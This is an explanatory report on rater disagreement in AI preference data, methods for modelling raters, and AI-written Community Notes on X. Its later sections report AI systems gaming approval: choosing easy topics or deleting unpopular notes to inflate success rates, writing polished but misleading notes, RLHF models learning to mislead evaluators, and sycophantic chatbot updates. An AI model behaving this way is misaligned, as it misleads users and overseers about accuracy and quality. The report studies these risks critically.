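Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested several methods on labels flipped to favour shorter answers. With at least 20% of labels flipped, Dr.DPO, which explicitly models noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. More recent work tests both kinds of error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes flips that depend on an answer's features, and *PORT* (2026) includes flips that depend on the reward difference between the two answers.

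In all of these tests, the researchers started with labels they treated as correct and reversed some of them. This is a fair way to find out whether a method can undo errors, but not whether it would preserve a real minority view, because every reversed label is wrong by design.

### How often do annotators disagree about AI answers?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four people compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The study counted a pair as diverging if people preferred different answers, unless all of the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

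They then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, sometimes several for one pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the same annotators twice. In one example, a person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Sensible people could prefer either answer, but the difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split, since a careless rater could have disagreed about the same pair.

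Zhang and colleagues' reward-model results don't depend on that interpretation. If reward models captured disagreement, the gap between the rewards for the two responses would be smaller in diverging pairs than in pairs on which people agreed. They tested models trained on majority labels, models trained on every label, and two large existing reward models. Using the gap to pick out diverging pairs gave an AUC of 0.40 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair with a 50/50 split should have a gap of zero, so the gap should have worked better than this. It may have failed because a reward model has only a few labels for each pair and has to generalise from the text.

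*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling rater disagreement when training language models. The team paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics, with about three people per answer. Raters gave different scores on 85% of answers, counting differences of a single point on a five-point scale. The team then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Some of this advantage may come from having roughly three times as many labels. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented the minority's views better.

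Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that choosing a single best answer hides other answers that people accept. For example, the answer to when Malaysia became independent could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. Each person could accept any number of answers, and at least two answers had majority support on 85 prompts (79%).

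That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they applied different but coherent standards. The study also didn't train a reward model, and people who accept three answers may still prefer one of them.

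### Do majority labels hide a dispute?

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what happens when a majority label replaces a split. It uses HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of the 950 test posts on which annotators disagreed, they split only between hate speech and offensive on 405 (42.6%). Three labels form three possible pairs, so disagreement is concentrated on this pair, but not extremely.

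The labellers also highlighted the words behind their decisions. When two people disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the overlap between their highlights was above 0.5 in 58.2% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Their average overlap was about the same as for people who chose the same label, so it's unlikely that most of them had missed the offending words. They may have had different thresholds for hate speech, but one label per person isn't enough to tell whether those thresholds were stable.

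A classifier trained on majority labels was 80% accurate on posts where labellers agreed and 58% accurate where they disagreed. Training on the proportions of labels instead did not significantly change accuracy, but it lowered the model's average confidence in its mistakes on the boundary between hateful and offensive from 0.71 to 0.65. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when only one answer counts as correct for a question that divided the labellers. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that reward models may be overconfident in the same way.

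### Unstable opinions and tired raters

Some people also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether annotators hold real preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. Their position paper includes an analysis of two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, they found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. People's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

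If this instability were random, leaving out the least consistent people would make little difference to the average. In PluriHarms, leaving them out changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But the difference could also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent people could therefore also remove people with moderate views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering improves a reward model.

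Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress during annotation could shift what people prefer. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no new ratings. They argue that the effects act like noise and average out if raters' moods vary independently around their normal state, but remain if working conditions keep pushing raters in one direction.

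Suppose 75% of raters prefer A when rested but only 45% do when exhausted. If half the labels come from exhausted raters, A's share is 60% and the fitted reward gap is 0.41, compared with 1.10 if every rater were rested. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Repeating a question during the same shift wouldn't reveal the effect of exhaustion either, because an exhausted rater might give the same answer twice.

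Other authors argue mainly from principle or existing research. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, warns that majority votes and high agreement targets can suppress minority views. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for preference datasets to keep each annotator's labels. Researchers can use these labels to study disagreement, but they must still judge whose preferences count when deciding which disagreements should influence a model.

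### How far does the comparison with X hold?

The ratings on X show that disagreement can be systematic on a large scale, since accounting for two viewpoint axes reduced squared prediction error by about two fifths. That figure can't be applied to AI preference data, because the two kinds of judgement differ in several ways.

Annotators usually compare two answers, so a rater's leniency cancels out because it raises both answers by the same amount. But comparisons don't show whether both answers are bad. A poor answer can win every comparison against worse ones, whereas a note on X that everyone dislikes gets a low score.

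Annotators usually judge the items they are given, which avoids the self-selection found on X. But assigning items lets the developer control the mix of raters, and when raters fall into consistent camps, that mix determines the reward gap. Annotators are also paid, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe annotation work as part of a managed system with training, qualification tests and feedback. Such a system can reduce carelessness, but like X's filters, it can also screen out people who disagree for good reasons.

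Raters on X often split over politics, whereas Zhang and colleagues most often traced disagreement to answer length. A left–right axis might explain little about whether people prefer a 53-word answer about necklaces or a 356-word one.

Unlike X's archive, preference datasets often contain only combined labels. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues needed the help of the datasets' creators to release the individual labels. Public preference data may therefore understate disagreement. Developers could measure the persistent part of disagreement by asking a sample of annotators to compare the same pairs again a few weeks later, in a different order and with the option of stating no preference.

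## Can modelling each rater recover a better signal?

Developers who know who gave each label can estimate how each person tends to judge and adjust for it when they combine the labels, instead of just averaging them. This is called rater modelling. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the classic method, which comes from work on medical records and estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

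The method alternates between two steps, according to Toloka's *DawidSkene* software documentation. The first uses the current best guess at the true answers to estimate how often each worker gets them wrong. The second uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. A worker who is right 90% of the time calls it true, and two workers who are right 60% of the time call it false. The probability that it is true is:

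(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

The one careful worker outweighs the other two, which a majority vote would never allow.

The method goes wrong when raters agree for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose six of ten raters support one party, four support the other, and all ten rate every note by party. If the computer starts from the majority's answers, the six seem always right and the four always wrong. It then counts a Helpful rating from any of the four as evidence that the note is unhelpful. More rounds don't correct this, because the error rates and the supposed true answers already match perfectly. Goyal and colleagues raise this objection to using such methods on Community Notes, where a partisan's ratings can be so consistent that they look reliable.

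### Rewarding raters who track quality

Goyal and colleagues' alternative, quality-sensitive matrix factorisation, keeps X's viewpoint factors and adds one number for each rater:

predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + (rater sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor)

Sensitivity measures how strongly a person's ratings rise with the note intercept, after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint. X's model in effect sets it to 1 for everybody. The new model can't make it negative, and a penalty pulls it towards 1, so newcomers start with ordinary influence. If the other estimates stay fixed, the score of a note becomes:

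note intercept = sum of (sensitivity × adjusted rating) / (sum of squared sensitivities + penalty)

Suppose five of a note's raters have a sensitivity of 1 and adjusted ratings of 0.4, while the other five click at random, with a sensitivity of 0 and adjusted ratings that average zero. Ignoring the penalty, X's model gives the note 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.4. Real raters differ less than this, and about 90% of them have between 0.70 and 1.28 times the standard influence.

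The approach makes sense only if sensitivity is a lasting trait. To test this, the researchers took everyone with at least 20 ratings, split each person's ratings at random into two halves, and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.408 overall, rising from 0.327 for people with 20 to 50 ratings to 0.890 for those with 500 or more. Adjusting for viewpoint lowered the overall correlation only to 0.391.

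Sensitivity is therefore fairly stable, but it isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. The note intercepts come from the same crowd, so high sensitivity means that someone's ratings follow what people across the political divide find helpful.

The main practical gain is speed. Goyal and colleagues measured it on the same 45 million ratings from 412,381 people, with the method they used to compare one axis with two. Every note in this test eventually received at least 200 ratings.

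| Ratings used | Error, X's basic model | Error, quality-sensitive model | Saving in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.468 | 0.328 | 26.7% |
| 40 | 0.249 | 0.169 | 25.7% |
| 80 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 30.1% |
| 160 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 40.0% |

The last column shows how many fewer ratings the new model needs to match the basic model's error. Where the basic model needs 40 ratings, the new one needs about 30. But X gets a note's earliest ratings first, not a random sample, and early raters may differ from later ones. The researchers also tested ratings in the order they arrived. Interpolating between those results suggests that the new model needs about 25% to 28% fewer ratings.

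Because this test can't show whether a model's later estimates are right, the researchers also simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they had set. With no bad raters, the error fell only from 0.107 to 0.101. When 30% of raters ignored quality and instead voted by party, clicked at random or always gave the same answer, the error fell from 0.194 to 0.143. The simulation didn't include a plausible mistake that good raters also make, which would be harder to correct.

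The model also offers some protection against coordinated groups. In simulated attacks on real notes, it reduced the average squared shift in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%. Attackers could still gain influence by rating honestly for a while, and a large enough group could shift the note scores that the model uses to judge each rater's sensitivity.

### Rewarding raters who are predictable

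Alimohammadi and colleagues wanted a way to weight raters that wouldn't encourage them to conform, as they believe X's points system does. Their algorithm first fits X's usual model and subtracts the global mean, leniency, note intercept and viewpoint from each rating. It squares what remains, averages the squares for each rater, and fits the model again with this weight on each of the person's ratings:

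weight = 1 / rater's average squared remainder

If one person's ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.2 and another's by 0.4, their weights are 25 and 6.25, so the more predictable person's ratings count four times as much.

The researchers tested predictions one week ahead, from July 2023 to June 2024. The weighted model's mean absolute error was 5.73% lower than the unweighted model's, and its median was 27.99% lower. Typical predictions seem to have improved a lot, while the largest errors changed much less. The researchers also prove that their weights give the most precise note scores in the long run if raters report their honest views and make independent errors. Their evidence of conformity casts doubt on the honesty assumption, and they leave open whether the weights would make raters more honest.

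Rewarding predictability is questionable, though, because it can give partisans more weight than moderates. A yes-or-no rating with probability p of being Helpful has a variance of p × (1 − p). If viewpoint makes a partisan's rating 95% certain, its variance is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a moderate who is equally likely to go either way. The partisan's rating would therefore count more than five times as much. When Goyal and colleagues calculated a similar weight from their data, it rose sharply with a rater's distance from the political centre.

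They didn't run Alimohammadi and colleagues' full algorithm, which subtracts the effect of viewpoint from ratings and so limits how far partisans can push a note towards their own side. But if a partisan ignores quality, what is left of their rating after the subtraction contains no information about whether the note is good. Giving that person more weight dilutes the information from everyone else.

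| Type of rater | Quality-sensitive model | Two-stage weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rates by party and ignores quality | Loses influence | Tends to gain influence |
| Clicks at random | Loses influence | Loses influence |
| Follows the view of quality that both camps share | Gains influence | Tends to gain influence |
| Objects to errors that nearly everyone else misses | Loses influence unless others come round | Tends to lose influence |

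Neither method can detect an error that the whole crowd shares. Suppose a polished but false note leads raters on both sides to score it 0.3 too high. Both methods add the extra 0.3 to the note intercept, so none of these raters look unusual, and an expert who rejects the note looks erratic.

Goyal and colleagues reply that the expert will regain influence once others learn the truth and rate accordingly, but that may never happen on a specialist subject. Alimohammadi and colleagues' method protects people who disagree consistently, but only if leniency or viewpoint explains their disagreement. Neither explains why an expert objects only to the inaccurate notes.

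### Letting the designer choose a jury

AI developers can model annotators in the same way, and can also ask them about themselves. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 online comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators also stated their gender, race, politics and other traits. The model predicts the rating an annotator would give a comment from the comment's text, the annotator's ID and the annotator's traits.

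The designer then describes who should fill each of 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median of those averages. This limits the effect of bad predictions about a few jurors, but not of errors that affect most of them.

On comments left out of training, an ordinary classifier missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Using annotators' group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their IDs reduced it to 0.61. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals beyond the groups they belonged to.

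Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. On average, the 16 usable juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual. Some of these changes may come from the better model rather than the choice of jurors. A comparison with a jury that matched the original annotators would have separated the two effects.

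### Reward models that allow for disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models for data with hidden context. These models give each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people may disagree, but it doesn't show who disagrees. A cautious developer could choose answers by the low end of the range.

A mixture model assumes a few types of rater and estimates a separate reward for each type and the share of people who belong to it. It can represent two camps that consistently disagree if it has several judgements from each person.

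A personalised reward model predicts how much a particular user will like an answer. Some versions take a description of the user or their past choices as extra input, while others store separate settings for each user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, share most of the model between users and change only a few weights:

reward for a user = (weight 1 × base reward 1) + (weight 2 × base reward 2) + …

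Suppose one base reward favours brevity and the other favours detail. The short answer about necklaces scores 1 for brevity and 0 for detail, and the long answer scores the reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a 65% chance of preferring the short answer. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the chance is 40%. In practice the model learns its base rewards from data, and they may not have such clear meanings.

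This resembles X's model, which multiplies a rater's factor by a note's factor. But here the base rewards depend on the text, so the model can score answers that nobody has rated.

A new user supplies only a few comparisons, so Cai and colleagues train the model to adapt quickly. For each user in the training data, they adjust the weights using some of that user's comparisons and test the result on the rest. They look for starting weights from which this small adjustment works well, with extra emphasis on users who are hard to predict. They report that the method consistently beats earlier ones.

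### What do datasets with rater identities show?

Researchers can train and test such models only on data that shows who made each choice. PRISM is a widely used dataset of this kind. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares it with Community Alignment, a larger dataset built by researchers led by Meta.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
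| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

When only one person judges each prompt, two people's choices may differ because of their prompts rather than their tastes. Community Alignment includes prompts judged by more than one person, so researchers can compare people directly.

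The preferences a rater model can recover also depend on the answers people can choose from. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each country. But the English answers of 21 language models leaned so consistently towards secular and individualist values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. If a grieving person is offered only secular answers, their choice can't show that they wanted a religious one, and no rater model can recover that preference from it.

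Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Community Alignment uses this technique to produce the answers that annotators compare.

Personalised models have improved, but recent gains are small. In tests on PRISM and Chatbot Arena data, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains over the previous best method of 2.77% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.99% for one with 70 billion. Its macro accuracy of 65.21% was the highest of the methods compared, but guessing between two answers would give 50%.

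*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the best general model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. Newer models may do better, but larger models didn't always score higher. A reward model with 7 billion parameters outscored a 20-billion-parameter version from the same family in every area. Some models beat chance without any profile of the user, as expected if many personal preferences are also widely shared. A high score is therefore evidence of personalisation only if it exceeds the score of a model that lacks the profile.

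### Whom do the models predict badly?

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets about subjects such as hate speech and politeness. They hid some of each dataset's labels and checked how well the algorithms predicted them. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more often with others on the same texts.

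Rater modelling may therefore work least well for the people it is supposed to represent. Part of this is probably unavoidable, because raters who answer carelessly will disagree with others and be hard to predict.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that the algorithms did worse for people who had given fewer labels. This seems to conflict with the split-half test on Community Notes, in which estimates of sensitivity became far more reliable with more ratings. But people who label more may differ in other ways from those who label less, and their study didn't vary how much data it used from each person. Retraining the models after deleting a random half of each person's labels would test the effect of sparse data more directly.

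### Privacy and stereotypes

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who share little data may be predicted just as accurately, which would be good for privacy. This reading is optimistic because the result was not statistically significant. Detailed profiles carry clear risks. Gordon and colleagues point out that a trait such as sexual orientation may help a designer build a diverse jury but is also highly private, and that attackers might recover it from the data or link it to other records.

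X's model places raters on a largely political axis from their ratings alone, so removing demographic questions doesn't solve the problem. A long record of a person's preferences among AI answers could reveal just as much.

Demographic data helps predict individual judgements. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) sorted what annotators had written about themselves into categories such as demographics, attitudes and experiences. Demographic statements were the most useful category, but accuracy was only 67.4%.

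Treating a group's average as each member's opinion would misrepresent many people. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 73% of young Malays supported continued privileges for Malays and indigenous groups in Malaysia. A model that guessed this opinion from ethnicity alone would be wrong about more than a quarter of those respondents. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by modelling individuals and showing designers how much group members differ, but the designer still chooses jurors by group.

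### Whose judgement should count?

Researchers can test predictions of a person's answer by hiding that answer, but this can't show how much the person's judgement should count. In the same Malaysian survey, 49% of young people overall supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. A perfect model of every respondent would reproduce that split without showing which position, if either, a chatbot should take.

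A jury shows how the choice of raters can affect a decision. Suppose the system predicts that jurors from one group will rate a comment 0.4 for toxicity and jurors from another will rate it 1.8, and that an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. With six jurors from each group, the average is 1.1 and the comment is toxic. If one seat moves to the more tolerant group, the average falls to 0.98 and the comment is acceptable, even though the predictions for each group haven't changed. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision.

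Personalised models avoid this choice when each user can have a different answer, but not when one decision applies to everybody, as with a published note or a deleted comment. Even a private answer needs some limit on personalisation, because a user may prefer a false claim.

Goyal and colleagues argue that unequal weights are justified because Community Notes gathers information and is not an election. Their argument is strongest when the question is factual and some raters are better at answering it. It is much weaker when people want different things, as with the length of an answer or the limits of acceptable speech, because there is no correct answer to judge raters against. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it.

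## What happens when an AI system is optimised for crowd approval?

A model that predicts raters' judgements can also supply the reward for training an AI system. Li and colleagues proposed doing this with Community Notes in 2025, and called the method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. Preference-based training often relies on a small group of labellers, whereas this method would learn from everyone who rates notes. After the AI drafts a note, training would go through three steps:

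1. A reward model predicts how several different types of rater would judge the note.
2. The system combines these predictions into the note intercept that the note could expect from X's algorithm.
3. That expected intercept becomes the reward, so the AI becomes more likely to write notes that score well.

The intercept discounts approval that comes from one side, so the AI would gain little by pleasing only the larger camp.

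Li and colleagues warn of two risks in optimising an AI system for crowd approval. The first is "helpfulness hacking", where the AI writes polished but misleading notes. They expect this risk to grow as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. The second is uniformity, because an AI that only maximises the predicted score would soon settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or research. That might make notes more varied, but it wouldn't make them more accurate, since a false note can also be original.

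### Has anyone trained a model this way?

Nobody appears to have published a model trained on the expected note intercept. The nearest case is CN Grok, a version of X's AI model. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They gave Grok extra training on what people had previously found helpful, but they don't say what the reward was. They may have rewarded a predicted intercept or a note's final status, or trained the model to imitate successful notes.

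*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback for a different method. Its feedback comes from citations, and its model learns which of two pieces of research the scientific community received better. The method doesn't measure agreement between people who usually disagree, so the paper doesn't test the 2025 proposal.

An AI system can also be optimised for approval without any further training. CN Grok is one part of X's Community Writer, which uses predicted or actual ratings at four stages:

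- One model predicts which posts will get a published note, and the system skips most of the others.
- Two writing models produce up to three drafts each. The system keeps the draft from each that another model predicts raters will like best.
- Further models reject drafts that are unlikely to be published. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources, so this stage also checks some of the evidence.
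- Once a note has three ratings, the system checks it every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed. X tells the system how many ratings came from each side of the viewpoint axis.

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, described this as a way for models to learn continuously from the community, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

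*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes. Revisions tended to raise the note intercept, especially when a suggestion had challenged the draft's main claim. This is some evidence that raters respond to a note's substance as well as its style, although the intercept measures only approval, and the analysis of which suggestions helped rests on just 285 revisions. Even so, X published Collaborative Notes less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, and De and colleagues cite a shortage of ratings as a main reason.

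### Do raters prefer notes written by AI?

Li and Bakker ran their AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, and the comparison with human notes draws on 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The AI's advantage, measured on the rating scale from 0 to 1, varied with a rater's viewpoint factor, which is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones:

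AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × rater factor − 0.190 × (rater factor)²

| Rater factor | Predicted AI advantage |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| +0.5 | 0.01 |
| +0.8 | −0.09 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got more positive ratings than human notes across the political spectrum, which is true of the averages for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. But their formula implies that strongly right-leaning raters, those with a factor above about 0.55, preferred the human notes. This finding is tentative because a simple curve may fit poorly at the extremes, but it is a reason to look at these raters separately.

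The advantage also looks smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%.

On average, raters ticked good sources as a reason in 58.2% of favourable ratings of the AI's notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes. The AI's notes also did slightly better on unbiased language. Among raters who had some criticism, 24.0% called the AI's notes incorrect and 22.6% called the human notes incorrect, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI's notes therefore seem to have gained approval for their sourcing and tone without drawing fewer complaints about errors.

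The AI cited websites with somewhat higher ratings for factual reporting and credibility than the human writers did, although the ratings covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links. Better sourcing can be a real improvement, but a note can still misdescribe what a reliable website says.

The AI's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes. Critics called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of their ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. This was often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

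### Why do two studies give opposite publication rates?

Higher ratings did not get more of Li and Bakker's notes published. R Street, whose June 2026 study covers all the AI writers on X, found the reverse pattern:

| | Li and Bakker | R Street |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2025 to January 2026 | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| AI notes published | 13.07% | 18.0% |
| Human notes published | 18.02% | 8.9% |
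| AI writers | One | 24 |
| Human notes included | Only those on posts that the AI also noted | All |

The choice of posts could explain much of the contradiction. X gives AI writers posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading, while human contributors can write about anything, including posts that few people will see. Human notes did about twice as well on the posts in Li and Bakker's study as they did across the whole site. That difference is as large as the advantage R Street found for AI.

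R Street found that AI notes did better in every main topic category. For example, X published 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones. The mix of topics therefore can't explain the whole gap, but posts on the same topic still differ in how many people see them and how clearly they mislead.

Li and Bakker's AI was at a disadvantage because it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The AI's notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. In the comparison limited to people who had rated every note on a post, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes qualified for publication, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both rates are low because this comparison used far fewer ratings.

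Other AI writers may be faster or better. R Street found that the seven busiest accounts each got a Helpful verdict on more than 86% of the notes that received any verdict, while the weakest account's rate was 31.6%. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, X's Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed a note that stayed up.

Deleted notes can also distort the comparison. Suppose an AI submits 100 notes, X publishes nine, and the AI then deletes 50 of the others. The success rate among the remaining notes would be 18%, although only 9% of all the notes submitted succeeded. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, estimates that X's own AI accounts have a success rate of about 9% when deleted notes are included. R Street's data covers an earlier period, so it is unclear how much deletion affected its figure of 18.0%.

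R Street interprets its results as a quality advantage for AI, based partly on a second measure, the share of verdicts that were Helpful (88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans). This measure leaves out notes that got too few ratings, but it doesn't correct for the choice of posts. An AI can also raise this share by deleting unpopular notes before X rejects them. Li and Bakker's comparison on the same posts is better evidence about quality, and it shows a much smaller advantage.

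### How many published notes does AI write?

The share rose quickly in 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that a handful of accounts had overtaken human writers by May, and later figures are slightly higher:

| Period | AI writers counted | Share of published notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street |
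| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Six accounts run by X | 55% | DiResta |

The rows count different groups, so the total AI share in September was probably a little above 55%. The highest daily figure in *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* is 58.84%, on 5 May, but that includes Collaborative Notes.

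In May, Indicator attributed the AI notes to a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but in October DiResta reported that X ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but a weakness in this system could now affect more than half of the published notes.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and report that the number of notes published each day rose by 86.0% in the year after X admitted AI writers. If X's own accounts wrote 55% of the new total, everyone else wrote at most 0.45 × 1.86, or 84% of the earlier number. Human writers' output therefore seems to have fallen by at least 16%, far less than AI added. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different weeks. We also can't tell from it whether AI discouraged human writers, as Li and colleagues feared, or whether fewer people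 would have written notes anyway.

### How can an AI succeed more often without writing better notes?

It can choose easier subjects. Suppose an AI writes half of its notes about immigration and half about scams, and each half succeeds at the overall rate that Andreou and Sirivianos found for its topic, 6.7% for immigration and 27.2% for scams. Its success rate is:

(6.7% + 27.2%) / 2 = 17%

If the AI system writes only about scams, the rate rises to 27.2%, but none of its notes have improved, and posts about immigration no longer get notes.

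X's rules increase the reward for this change because they let an AI with a higher hit rate submit more notes. The hit rate is the number of published notes minus the number rejected, divided by the total. If X rejects none of its notes, the AI in this example could eventually submit about 317 notes a day with an even mix and 500 with scams alone. Switching to scams alone would raise its published notes from about 54 a day, including 11 about immigration, to 136, with none about immigration.

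R Street's figures for political notes show that AI writers were still covering contested subjects. But Miller and colleagues train their model for selecting posts on whether posts received a published note. If raters seldom agree about a subject, the model will tend to score posts about it lower, and the system will write fewer notes on those posts.

The researchers checked how many useful posts this model discards. X's largest feed for AI writers included 73.4% of the posts with a published human-written note, and 55.8% remained after the model filtered the feed. The test counts a discarded post as a loss only if someone's note on it was published, so it leaves out false posts that needed a correction but divided the raters.

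*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example of such a post. Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both humans and AI systems proposed notes, but none was published. An AI rewarded only when its notes are published would learn to avoid posts like these.

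An AI note writer has good reason to be selective, because raters are volunteers with limited time. In June 2026, X's Community Writer produced 52% of published notes while using 22% of ratings. It also takes demand into account, applying looser filters when more users ask for a note. But its success rate reflects its choice of posts as well as the quality of its notes, and X's quota rewards both.

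### Can approval rise without accuracy?

The system can become better at convincing people without becoming better at its task, as experiments with other AI systems have shown. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this when they tested models before and after preference-based training. People had a few minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and 18.3% on programming problems.

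In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. Users in its trials had seemed to like the new version.

Meta tried a similar reward, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would respond to an answer with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained on this reward, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. The researchers then trained new versions with different weights on the predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

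With the largest weight, users gave 28% more hearts in a live test, but the model's helpfulness and safety scores fell. Its tone became more cheerful, and too much optimisation could lead it to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave hearts when saying goodbye.

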